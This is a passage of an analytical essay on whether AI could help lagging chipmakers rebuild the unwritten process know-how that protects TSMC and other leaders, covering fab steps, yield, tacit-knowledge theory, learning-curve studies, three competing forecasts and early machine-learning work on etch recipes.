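# Could AI Erode the Tacit Knowledge That Protects Leading Chipmakers?

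## How chips are made and why the know-how is hard to copy

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. The most advanced chips hold tens of billions of transistors, which are electrical switches, joined by layers of metal wiring. Very few companies can make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, put Taiwan's share of the world's advanced capacity at over 90 per cent. China has spent tens of billions of dollars trying to close the gap but still trails by years.

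Some of the barriers that protect leading chipmakers are obvious, such as the price of a factory or a machine that only one firm knows how to build. The rest of their protection is tacit knowledge. Over decades, their engineers have learned how to get working chips out of a process that easily goes wrong, and they have never fully written down what they know. Artificial intelligence might weaken this protection. If software could recover the know-how from data or rediscover it by experiment, a company behind the frontier might catch up in fewer years, and policies that rely on its lag would work for less time. Whether that is plausible depends on what the know-how consists of, and therefore on how a wafer is processed.

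### From bare wafer to finished chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin polished discs that usually measure 300 mm across. It makes all the chips on a wafer together, sometimes hundreds at once. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes the cycle that builds them up. First, in deposition, a machine lays a thin film of insulator, conductor or semiconductor over the wafer. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. In lithography, ultraviolet light then passes through a photomask, a stencil of the circuit pattern, and prints the pattern in the resist. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, and etching removes the film under those gaps. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and cleans the wafer.

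Between these steps, ion implantation shoots foreign atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and polishing with a chemical slurry flattens the surface for the next layer. Inspection tools repeatedly measure film thickness, line width and alignment, and check for particles and broken patterns, because faults cost less when engineers find them early. The cycle then repeats with another film and another mask. The early rounds form the transistors and the later ones form the wiring above them. The most advanced chips take roughly a thousand steps and several months to make. Testers learn which chips work only after all these steps, and the wafer is then cut and packaged.

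Robots carry the wafers and the machines run themselves, so the fab needs people mostly to decide what the machines should do. The settings for one step on one machine, such as gas flows, pressure, power and time, make up a recipe. If a recipe has ten settings and an engineer considers five values for each, there are almost ten million combinations. The steps also depend on each other. An etch that works well on one film may cut too deep when the film beneath comes out slightly thinner, and the damage may show up only weeks later in an electrical test. Process development means finding recipes and combining them into a sequence that makes working chips. Engineers get results sooner by running wafers through only part of the sequence and by starting new batches before the old ones finish, but testing the full process still takes months.

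A node is a generation of chip manufacturing process. Names such as 7 nm and 3 nm once referred to a measured length but no longer do, and Grunewald and Phenicie compare them to "4G" and "5G" in telephones. Transistor density does change from node to node. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate of 216 million transistors per square millimetre for one of TSMC's 3 nm processes.

Density depends heavily on lithography, and lithography on the wavelength of light. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure (half the distance from one line to the next) is roughly

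half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a factor that reflects the skill of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light of 193 nm at best, with an NA of up to 1.35. That gives a floor of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and with the common NA of 0.33 the floor is about 10 nm. Real processes stay somewhat above both figures. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines.

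A fab without EUV can still make small features by multi-patterning, which means printing one fine layer in several coarser passes. The simplest version prints every second line, then shifts the pattern and prints the lines in between. Chinese fabs have relied on multi-patterning to reach 7 nm. Each additional mask adds lithography, etching and deposition steps, which raises the cost and keeps the chips in the fab longer (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). The extra work also creates more chances for error, and the passes have to line up to within a few nanometres. A company that replaces EUV with multi-patterning therefore needs more process know-how per layer than the company it is trying to catch up with.

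### Yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If D is the average number of such defects per square centimetre and A is the area of a chip, an average chip catches A × D of them, and the probability that a given chip catches none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

The formula gives lower yields for larger chips. Patel and colleagues put phone processors at about 1 cm² and Nvidia's largest graphics processors, which are widely used for AI, at close to 8 cm². The table compares a fairly big phone chip with an AI chip, each in a clean process and a dirtier one.

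| Chip | D = 0.1 per cm² | D = 0.4 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1.4 cm² | 87% | 57% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 45% | 4% |

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 chips of 8 cm². About 29 of them come out perfect in the cleaner process, and two or three in the dirtier one. A phone-chip business might survive this fourfold difference in defects, but it would ruin an AI-chip business that needed flawless chips. In practice, designers give AI chips more processing units than the product requires, and the maker switches off the faulty ones, so the usable yield is much higher than the formula gives. Defects also tend to cluster, which spares more chips than random scatter would. The formula also ignores systematic failures, which are common early in a new process and happen when a pattern prints badly every time.

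Yield learning is the long process of raising yield by finding and removing the causes of defects over many rounds of wafers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) describes a usual pattern in which as much as 90 per cent of output fails early in a chip's production and under 10 per cent fails once production has matured. Small gains at each step add up. If each of a thousand steps spared 99.9 per cent of chips, about 37 per cent would survive them all; at 99.99 per cent, about 90 per cent would. Because the improvement is spread over so many steps, a spy who stole the recipe for any one of them would gain very little.

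### What engineers know and have not written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people use but have not written down and may be unable to. In a paper on the subject, Polanyi suggested that telling is hard because people know many things only by relying on them while attending to something else, and those things lose their meaning when people focus on them directly. For example, an engineer who glances at a map of failed chips and suspects a certain machine may be unable to list the features of the map that led her to it, because her attention is on the machine.

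*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the best-known test of the idea of tacit knowledge. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a working one in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

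None of the people he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, phone calls and staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had one. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser himself, and both attempts failed. Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and some hosts answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

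But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that everybody at the time thought insignificant. Conversely, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which defeated one group. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

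Collins found that laboratories failed to copy the laser from publications alone, but he did not claim that this was impossible, since a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. One British and one French laboratory, working independently, had come within six months of the Canadians on a more complicated version of the laser. But a laser that fits on a bench is much easier to reinvent than a chipmaking process that has a thousand steps and takes months to test.

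Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge simply has not been written down, because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a group, and a person acquires it by living among its members, as cyclists learn how to behave in traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins adds that people can in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not the third, as far as he can foresee. He also notes there that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, which makes his own famous case somewhat less mysterious.

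Relational tacit knowledge is probably plentiful in a fab. For example, a technician might know that one etching chamber drifts for a few hours after cleaning, and compensate for it, without ever thinking to put this in the manual. Bodily skill matters less where robots handle the wafers, but maintenance and repair still require it. Collective knowledge is harder to pin down. It might include a shared sense of which alarms justify stopping production, or the way lithography and etching teams settle whose step should absorb an error. Collins's own example is baking. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable remains with people who share a culture of bread.

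Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that the third kind, collective tacit knowledge, exists as a separate thing. He objects that Collins has evidence only of social facts, meaning people interacting, and treats it as evidence of collective ones. If Turner is right, a fab's shared know-how is just what its staff have each picked up from one another, and a rival could in principle recover it piece by piece. If Collins is right, the rival would need long contact with the staff. On either view, much of the know-how remains unwritten for ordinary reasons such as haste, secrecy and the assumption that everyone already knows it.

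### How much experience is worth

Economists have tried to put numbers on all this by way of learning by doing, the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip. They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everybody else's:

experience = own output + a × (output of other firms in the same country) + b × (output of firms abroad)

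Cost then falls as a power of experience. The estimated learning rate averages 20 per cent, so each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by a fifth. The fractions a and b averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm. Whether the other firm was in the same country made little difference. Japanese firms learned no faster than the others, although many Americans at the time suspected they had some special gift.

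In a hypothetical market, a leader has made 10 million chips and its rivals 40 million. If the leader and a newcomer each learn 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of their own, the leader has the equivalent of 22 million chips of experience and the newcomer starts with 15 million. At a 20 per cent learning rate, the newcomer's costs exceed the leader's by about 13 per cent, other things equal, which a patient government could easily cover with subsidies. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven new firms entered the market when the 64K chip arrived, while five left.

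This finding seems to count against the idea of a moat, an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, but there are reasons to discount it. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices using a model of competition. Their data also could not show how the learning spread. It may have spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs, or friendly trades of information, all of which depend on people and firms being willing to deal with each other. They also studied memory chips from the 1970s and 1980s, which took far fewer steps to make than a modern processor.

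Goldberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with data on contract chipmakers from 2004 to 2019. They found a learning rate of around 22 per cent, close to the earlier estimate, and again strong spillovers across borders. Unlike the earlier study, they found that a firm's experience with one generation of technology lowered its costs for others, which favours companies that have produced every generation. Their data identify a fab's country but not its owner, so they had to treat each country as a single firm. The spillovers they measure include both know-how and better machines from shared suppliers.

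Their reading of the spillovers still seems right. Firms pass knowledge across borders by investing, licensing and working with common customers and suppliers, and they can stop doing so. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States whose chip industry grew up without substantial foreign technology. The leading firms and their governments therefore partly control the spillover fraction, and a company they cut off should expect a lower one than the historical average.

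In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) attributed the learning curve to deliberate work on yield, whereas earlier studies had mostly treated it as a by-product of output. If learning comes from experiments and diagnosis, better experiments and diagnosis could in principle speed it up. They also found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site where they develop it, and is lost when the process moves to another site.

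TSMC has had both difficulty and success in moving its know-how to American fabs, as Patel and colleagues recount. Its first, WaferTech in Washington State, began in 1996 and took four years to stabilise, with profit margins 20 to 25 per cent below those on identical products from Taiwan. Early yield at its newer Arizona site was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because engineers in Taiwan had spent more than two years tuning the process before the move, and Arizona began with small chips, which yield better. Even so, the Arizona result is fair evidence that a company can transfer its own know-how overseas when it wants to.

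### Four barriers to entry

A company that wants to make advanced chips faces four separate obstacles, and people get the argument about AI wrong when they treat them as one. Grunewald and Phenicie give a similar list of inputs but add chip-design software, which concerns designers more than fabs.

Written knowledge, which includes patents, papers, manuals and recipes on file, is the lowest barrier. A newcomer can get it by doing its own research, buying licences, taking rivals' chips apart or stealing documents. The laser builders Collins studied eventually had a considerable literature, but it was not enough on its own.

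Tacit knowledge takes longer to acquire because people learn it over years on the job. Companies usually try to speed this up by hiring people who already have it. This works up to a point, but each engineer has only part of what a large organisation knows, and must adapt it to new machines and colleagues.

Fabs also depend on equipment and materials from outside suppliers. However well a fab's staff understand chipmaking, they cannot build an EUV scanner. Some chipmaking machines cost billions of dollars to develop, and their makers have their own tacit knowledge, which a country shut out by export controls would also have to rebuild. Problems with materials can stop production too. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at a gas supplier in Arizona sent impure gases into TSMC's fab and forced it to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

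Chipmaking also requires capital. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that a modern fab costs $10 billion and takes about three years to build, while Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost at around $20 billion. Governments can supply money more readily than the other things chipmaking requires, which is perhaps why they so often start there. But money spent without know-how tends to buy idle or low-yielding machines, and Grunewald and Phenicie doubt how well China's leading chip companies can absorb more of it.

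Comparing Samsung and TSMC at the 3 nm node comes close to isolating the value of tacit knowledge, because both had EUV machines, ample money and the same published science. Press reports cited by Grunewald and Phenicie put Samsung's initial yield in 2022 at 10 to 20 per cent, and that of TSMC, which started mass production a few months later, at 60 to 80 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Samsung had moved to a new and more difficult transistor design while TSMC kept the old one for another generation. But knowing that the old design would work for one more node, and how to get good yields from it, was itself know-how.

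## Three views of what AI will do to the leaders' advantage

AI seems more likely to lower the barriers that come from knowledge than those that come from equipment and capital, but people disagree about how much it would lower the knowledge barriers and for whom. Some expect AI to make unwritten know-how easy to rebuild, so that companies behind the frontier catch up sooner. Others think machines and physical processes set the pace of chipmaking, so faster thinking would change little. A third group expects the leaders to gain most, because they have the best data, the most computing power and the strongest AI models.

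Hardly any of the arguments below were originally about know-how in fabs. One essay is about how AI might speed up its own progress, a Samsung engineer's estimate is about world chip output, and an interview with a chip analyst is about competition between the United States and China. Applying them to whether lagging chipmakers can catch up takes an extra inference or two, and those inferences are often the uncertain part.

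### AI makes the know-how cheap to rebuild

The most ambitious source for this view is *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The essay builds on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that once machines can design better machines, each improvement may speed up the next. It describes three feedback loops through which this could happen.

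In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips, developers use them to train and run stronger models, and those models do more and better research on the next chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too. The chip technology loop matters most for tacit knowledge, because AI could not complete that loop without doing the work of process engineers.

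A loop accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before. Forethought reads the historical data as showing that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment, so the return to thinking alone must be lower, and it will fall further as chips approach physical limits. Even so, Forethought puts the chance that the chip technology loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 65 per cent, leaving aside regulation and conflict. It estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold in all.

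Each round of the loop would still take time. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories takes months, and printing a useful stock of chips takes many months more. Building a new fab takes years. A fab can often start printing a new chip design at once, but it has to wait for an improved EUV machine to be built and installed. Forethought expects these delays to shrink, because AI will speed up the quickest parts first and that progress will help shorten the rest. In its fastest scenario, AI software improves enormously within months and cuts the delays in chipmaking before the chip loops properly begin.

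In Forethought's essay, tacit knowledge delays the automation of chip research relative to software research but does not prevent it. Specialists pass their knowledge "from master to apprentice" and do not work at AI companies, so AI developers have little of it to train on. Chip research tasks are also more varied than software tasks, and checking whether an attempt succeeded usually takes a physical experiment.

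If progress depends on software and chip technology, Forethought expects it to involve the United States and the allies that dominate the supply chain (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands). If progress also depends on building many more factories, it thinks countries such as China and Saudi Arabia are more likely to play a large part, because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly. Their strength in that scenario comes from construction and permissive regulation, not from learning what TSMC knows.

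The argument for faster catch-up therefore needs a stronger claim than the essay makes. If AI can do the work of TSMC's process engineers at all, the ability no longer depends on years spent at TSMC. A company elsewhere with capable AI and enough test wafers could work out what TSMC's engineers know without hiring any of them. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. On this view, AI would let an outsider reinvent even a manufacturing process of a thousand steps.

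A follower also knows that the result is achievable, which the leader could not know when it started. When Samsung adopted a new transistor design at 3 nm and TSMC kept the old one, neither company could be sure how its choice would turn out. Anyone developing a 3 nm process today knows how both choices turned out. A follower therefore spends less on dead ends, and its managers have more reason to persist through a bad year.

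The follower can also buy a finished chip, slice it open and measure its films and transistors under an electron microscope. The measurements don't reveal the recipe, but they make the search for it easier to automate, because software can score each trial by how close it comes to the measured chip. Engineers then no longer need to judge what a good result looks like.

This help ends when the follower has to take a different route from the leader. TSMC's first 7 nm process used DUV machines, so Chinese fabs that reached 7 nm with DUV were repeating something that had already worked. From 5 nm on, TSMC has used EUV, so its success at those nodes is weak evidence that a fab with only DUV machines can make the same chips at a worthwhile yield.

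For AI to make the know-how cheap to rebuild, four things have to be true:

1. AI can find good recipes, and fit them into a working sequence, with far fewer test wafers than engineers need now.
2. AI can either capture what engineers have not written down or manage without it.
3. Missing know-how holds followers back at least as much as missing machines and materials do.
4. Followers can get AI that is good enough for the job.

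### Machines and physical time set the pace

John Coleman builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. In February 2026, on his LessWrong page, *John Coleman's Shortform*, he asked what would happen to chip output if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed. SEMI, an industry association, projects that capacity for chips at 7 nm and below will grow by 14 per cent a year, and he thought the new AI would raise that to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent. The effect is small for so large an assumption, since three years of growth at 14 per cent make output 48 per cent larger, and three years at Coleman's faster rates make it 59 to 65 per cent larger.

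Coleman expects so little because most of the waiting in chipmaking has nothing to do with office work. He estimates that an EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. ASML's suppliers also need time for steps such as grinding optics. The concrete in a new fab takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear.

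Yield learning is slow for similar reasons. Each round of wafers takes months, some failures appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and others don't show up in the sensor data. Coleman says leading fabs have usually needed one to two years to work through such problems. AI could help a fab analyze results sooner and choose better trials, but the fab would still have to run them.

He does not expect humanoid robots to make much difference. The work left for them would be maintenance and repair, where a robot that fitted the wrong seal in an expensive tool would cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than one per cent. Technicians are in short supply, but training a beginner takes eight to ten weeks, much less time than building a scanner.

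The post gives EUV production as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for all of 2026. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024. The quarterly figure overstates supply fourfold, so correcting it helps Coleman's case. The shortage is also likely to last. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that even the expanded capacity ASML has planned for those years will not fully meet demand.

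The same company reports suggest that Coleman's baseline may be too low. ASML plans to add 30 per cent to its EUV capacity in 2027 and is studying another 30 per cent for 2028, which would take it from 65 machines a year to about 85 and then about 110. If the world's advanced chip capacity grows in proportion to the number of machines in place, raising its growth from 14 to 18 per cent a year would take roughly 30 per cent more new machines each year, which is the increase ASML already plans for 2027. The whole gain that Coleman attributes to a tenfold speed-up of office work is therefore about as large as the gain from one round of expansion in a boom. If his baseline is too low, his figures are a less reliable guide to how much AI could add.

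Coleman calls the estimate a guess based on personal experience, and he relied heavily on an AI model to research and write the post. He is 70 to 80 per cent confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident in his assumptions about AI. He also lists developments that would change his mind, including AI that predicts yield accurately without running wafers, a new way of printing fine patterns without EUV, and a rise in ASML's production to 200 or more EUV machines a year within two years, which is far more than ASML plans to make.

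More important for catch-up, Coleman's figures concern output. A chipmaker with a working process can increase output by building another fab like the ones it has, but a follower must first get the process working. The tasks Coleman thinks AI would speed up include analyzing defects, searching for better settings and tracing faults to their causes, all skills that followers lack. Someone could therefore accept his growth rates in full and still expect China to catch up years sooner. His point about test wafers does apply to followers, since wafers take months to cross a fab in Shanghai just as they do in Texas.

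Coleman says little about unwritten knowledge. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey discusses it in a March 2026 Taipei Times article, though he writes about industry in general and does not mention chips. He disputes Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* had superb engines but broke apart because a rubber seal failed in the cold. He argues that if AI automates the early links, people move to the remaining ones, where judgement and practical know-how decide the outcome.

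Much of that know-how is local. After Henry Ford reorganised car production, delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union came to study his factories in person. They wanted to learn the order of the work, the tooling and how people on the shop floor solved problems from day to day, which no blueprint recorded. Frey says Toyota's system of lean production was hard to copy for the same reason. Chinese chipmakers under export controls can't learn from TSMC this way, because TSMC will not let them tour its factories.

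Frey considers the objection that companies could collect this knowledge by putting sensors, cameras and microphones everywhere. He replies that this assumes workers would share what they know while being monitored, and that it would conflict with European privacy law. The legal point has little force in chipmaking, since the most advanced fabs are in Asia and their machines already log sensor readings for every wafer. The point about workers is stronger, because engineers whose pay and standing depend on what they know have good reason to keep some of it from a recording system, in Taiwan as much as in Germany.

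The case for physical limits rests on these premises:

1. Simulation will not replace test wafers, and the time a wafer spends in the fab will not shrink much.
2. A follower needs many rounds of wafers however well it analyses each one.
3. Followers cannot buy the machines they lack, and AI will not soon help them to build their own.
4. A large part of the know-how exists only in the routines of people who work together on one site.

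### AI helps the leaders most

If AI improves chipmaking, the leaders can use it too, and their AI may be better. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel argued that rapid AI progress favours the United States and slow progress favours China.

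According to Patel, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, added $4 billion to its annualized revenue in January 2026 and $6 billion in February, bringing it to about $20 billion. Serving those customers took hardware that had cost about $50 billion. American companies were investing nearly a trillion dollars in data centres that year, and Chinese companies had built nothing on that scale. Patel expected Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold again, and he thought Chinese firms would not have enough chips to serve that many customers even if their models were good enough.

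Computing power reinforces the effect. The industry measures it by the electricity it draws, and Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each had two gigawatts or slightly more in early 2026. He expected both to reach ten by the end of 2027. Chinese AI companies were growing much more slowly and had kept up partly through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Patel expects this to get harder as American companies stop showing a model's reasoning and sell finished work, such as a completed piece of software. American models would then pull ahead, and the added revenue would pay for still more computing power.

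This depends on the investment paying off. Patel thinks that if the returns are middling, the United States will have built a lot of capacity for little reward, while China builds a complete domestic chip supply chain. China has more engineers working on the problem and is more willing to spend, and at some point it could outproduce the West and its partners. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summed this up as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." The guest agreed up to a point. He said he did not know what "fast" meant, and that the United States could win without artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He also warned that forecasts as far out as 2035 have very wide margins of error.

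The interview is about AI companies, capital and industrial scale, so applying this view to fab know-how requires a further claim, that the leader has better data for training AI. TSMC has records of millions of wafers, including failures that nobody publishes. A follower can build its AI tools on papers, patents and its own much smaller history. Forethought remarks that AI developers cannot easily get data on chip research, and getting it is even harder for a developer in a country that TSMC's engineers don't want to help. A model trained on TSMC's records might learn, for example, which small drift in an etching chamber precedes a week of low yields. Without those records, a follower would have to go through the low yields first to learn the same thing.

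Suppliers add to the leaders' advantage. ASML says it uses AI to bring products to market sooner, to diagnose faults in customers' machines and to correct for disturbances during printing, where a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. In 2025 it spent €1.3 billion on a stake of about 11 per cent in Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. ASML's own account is good evidence that the leaders' suppliers are adopting AI, but not of how much time it saves them. Any benefit goes first to chipmakers that can buy ASML's best machines, which Chinese firms cannot.

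The weak point in this argument is that the AI leaders and the chip leaders are different companies, mostly on opposite sides of the Pacific. To combine its wafer data with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, TSMC would have to trust an American AI company with its most valuable secrets. Otherwise it would have to make do with whatever models it could run on its own premises. Chinese chipmakers and AI developers answer to the same government, which could order them to cooperate. A fab also may not need the strongest general model to tune an etching step. Patel thought Chinese models had been as competitive as ever a few months before he spoke, although the newest American models had since widened the gap.

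Those who expect the leaders to gain most are relying on the following:

1. AI tools work much better with a long record of a fab's own wafers than with public knowledge.
2. Followers cannot get models and computing power close to what the leaders have.
3. AI earns enough, soon enough, to pay for its own expansion.
4. The wealth and the models of the AI companies reach the leading fabs, and do so before followers adopt AI of their own.

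### Where the views part

The three views differ on which quantities AI would change in the learning-by-doing model that Irwin and Klenow used. In the earlier example of a leader and a newcomer, firms learned 0.3 times as much from another firm's chip as from one of their own, the learning rate was 20 per cent, and the newcomer's costs were about 13 per cent above the leader's. The table gives the newcomer's extra cost if AI raises the 0.3 to 0.6, the learning rate to 30 per cent, or both. These values are made up for illustration.

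| Learning rate | Fraction learned from others: 0.3 | Fraction learned from others: 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 13% | 4% |
| 30 per cent | 22% | 7% |

If AI mainly helps firms absorb or rediscover what others know, the gap shrinks to 4 per cent. If it mainly helps each firm learn more from its existing experience, the gap grows to 22 per cent, although the newcomer's costs also fall. The company that has processed the most wafers gains most from a tool that makes everybody better at learning from them. People who stress machines and physical time would say that AI will change neither number much, and that a newcomer short of machines will be slow to gain its own experience.

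The disagreement comes down to six points, all of which evidence can address.

1. **How many rounds of wafers AI can save.** Nobody disputes that a wafer takes months to make. If AI only reads the results faster, the follower saves days or weeks in each round. If it reaches a working process in half as many rounds, the follower saves half the time. Trials that set algorithms against engineers on the same task are the best evidence, especially if the gains hold for long sequences of steps as well as for single ones.

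2. **Whether AI in a running fab depends on that fab's own history.** If a tool trained in one fab works nearly as well in another, a follower can buy or copy it. If it has to learn each fab afresh from years of records, the leaders keep their advantage. Hatch and Mowery's finding that some process knowledge is lost in a move between sites is a reason to expect the second.

3. **Whether AI can capture what engineers do not write down.** Forethought treats the master-and-apprentice character of chip research as a cause of delay, and Frey treats local know-how as a lasting bottleneck. Both could be partly right. Knowledge that stays unwritten through haste or habit should be much easier to collect than knowledge that a group holds in common or that an engineer would rather keep.

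4. **What holds followers back at present.** AI that supplies know-how will do little for a company that has the know-how and lacks the machines. China's attempts to catch up are the obvious test. They are an imperfect one, because export controls have cut Chinese firms off from machines and from foreign engineers at the same time.

5. **Who gets the better AI, and when.** Patel's argument depends on a widening gap between American and Chinese models and on the gap mattering inside a fab. Even if it does widen, an older model that a follower can run freely may be enough for most process work.

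6. **What counts as catching up.** Suppose a follower is six years behind a leader that brings out a new node every two years, so it trails by three nodes. If AI doubles the speed of both, the follower reaches today's leading node in three years instead of six, and by then the leader is again three nodes ahead. Someone who measures the advantage in nodes would say that nothing had changed. Someone who cares about when China can make a particular chip would say that the wait had halved.

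## What machine learning has done for process development

Whether AI can help lagging chipmakers catch up faster depends first on how many rounds of test wafers it can save. Researchers have applied machine learning to process development for some years, nearly always to one step at a time. In the best-known trial, algorithms and professional engineers worked on the same etching problem under the same cost rules. Algorithms alone did much worse than the engineers, but an engineer and an algorithm working in turn did better than either alone.

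### Why a good recipe is hard to find

A plasma etcher turns gases into ions and reactive fragments, which eat away the film wherever the mask leaves it exposed. The engineer sets the pressure, the wafer temperature, the flow of each gas and the radio-frequency power that creates the plasma and drives ions into the wafer. The usual gases for etching silicon dioxide contain carbon and fluorine. They remove the oxide but also leave a Teflon-like coating that protects the mask and the sides of the hole. Oxygen thins that coating. The hole bulges and the mask wears away if the coating is too thin, while too thick a coating clogs the hole before it is deep enough. An engineer who changes one gas flow to correct the width of a hole can therefore spoil its depth.

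Each attempt is also expensive. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, estimate that one experiment costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy. Engineers therefore test around a hundred recipes for a step, out of what may be many trillions. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself at almost no cost, but a program learning to etch has only those hundred or so results. Kanarik and colleagues call this the "little data" problem. Tight targets make it worse, because a recipe has to meet the targets for several measurements at once.

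### One round of Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is an algorithm that uses a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next experiment. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that uses it to grow thin films. The machine vaporises a piece of material with laser pulses, and the vapour settles on a heated surface. The algorithm controls the temperature, the oxygen pressure and the rate of the laser pulses. After each film, image-recognition software turns electron-diffraction patterns into a single quality score, which the algorithm uses to choose the next settings.

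The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For a single setting, it describes how closely the scores at two values x₁ and x₂ go together by

K(x₁, x₂) = σ² × exp(−(x₁ − x₂)² / 2l²)

Here σ is how widely scores vary, and l is roughly how far the setting can move before an old result stops being informative. Suppose films usually score about 50, give or take 10, and l is 20 °C for temperature. One film, grown at 600 °C, has scored 60. For a temperature d degrees away, let r = exp(−d² / 2l²), which is 1 at the tested temperature and falls towards 0 far from it. Ignoring measurement error, the model gives

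predicted score = 50 + 10r

uncertainty = 10 × √(1 − r²)

The algorithm now needs a rule for weighing a good prediction against an unexplored region. A common one, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty (two in this made-up example) to the prediction and picks the setting with the highest total.

| Temperature | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
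| 610 °C | 58.8 | 4.7 | 68.2 |
| 625 °C | 54.6 | 8.9 | 72.4 |
| 660 °C | 50.1 | 10.0 | 70.1 |

Repeating 600 °C would add no new information, and the good result is little help in predicting the outcome at 660 °C, so the algorithm tries 625 °C. If that film scored 70, the same calculation would put the next trial a little above 640 °C. If it scored 40, the algorithm would search below 600 °C.

This works well with one to three settings. With ten or more, almost every possible recipe is still far from any tested one after a few dozen trials. The model then predicts an average score and high uncertainty nearly everywhere, so its choices are little better than guesses until it finds a promising region.

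### The Lam Research game

Kanarik and colleagues all worked at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition machines. They wanted to know whether algorithms could find a recipe more cheaply than an experienced engineer. Real wafers, machines and measurements vary, which would have made the comparison less reliable, so they built a simulated etcher and made the task a game.

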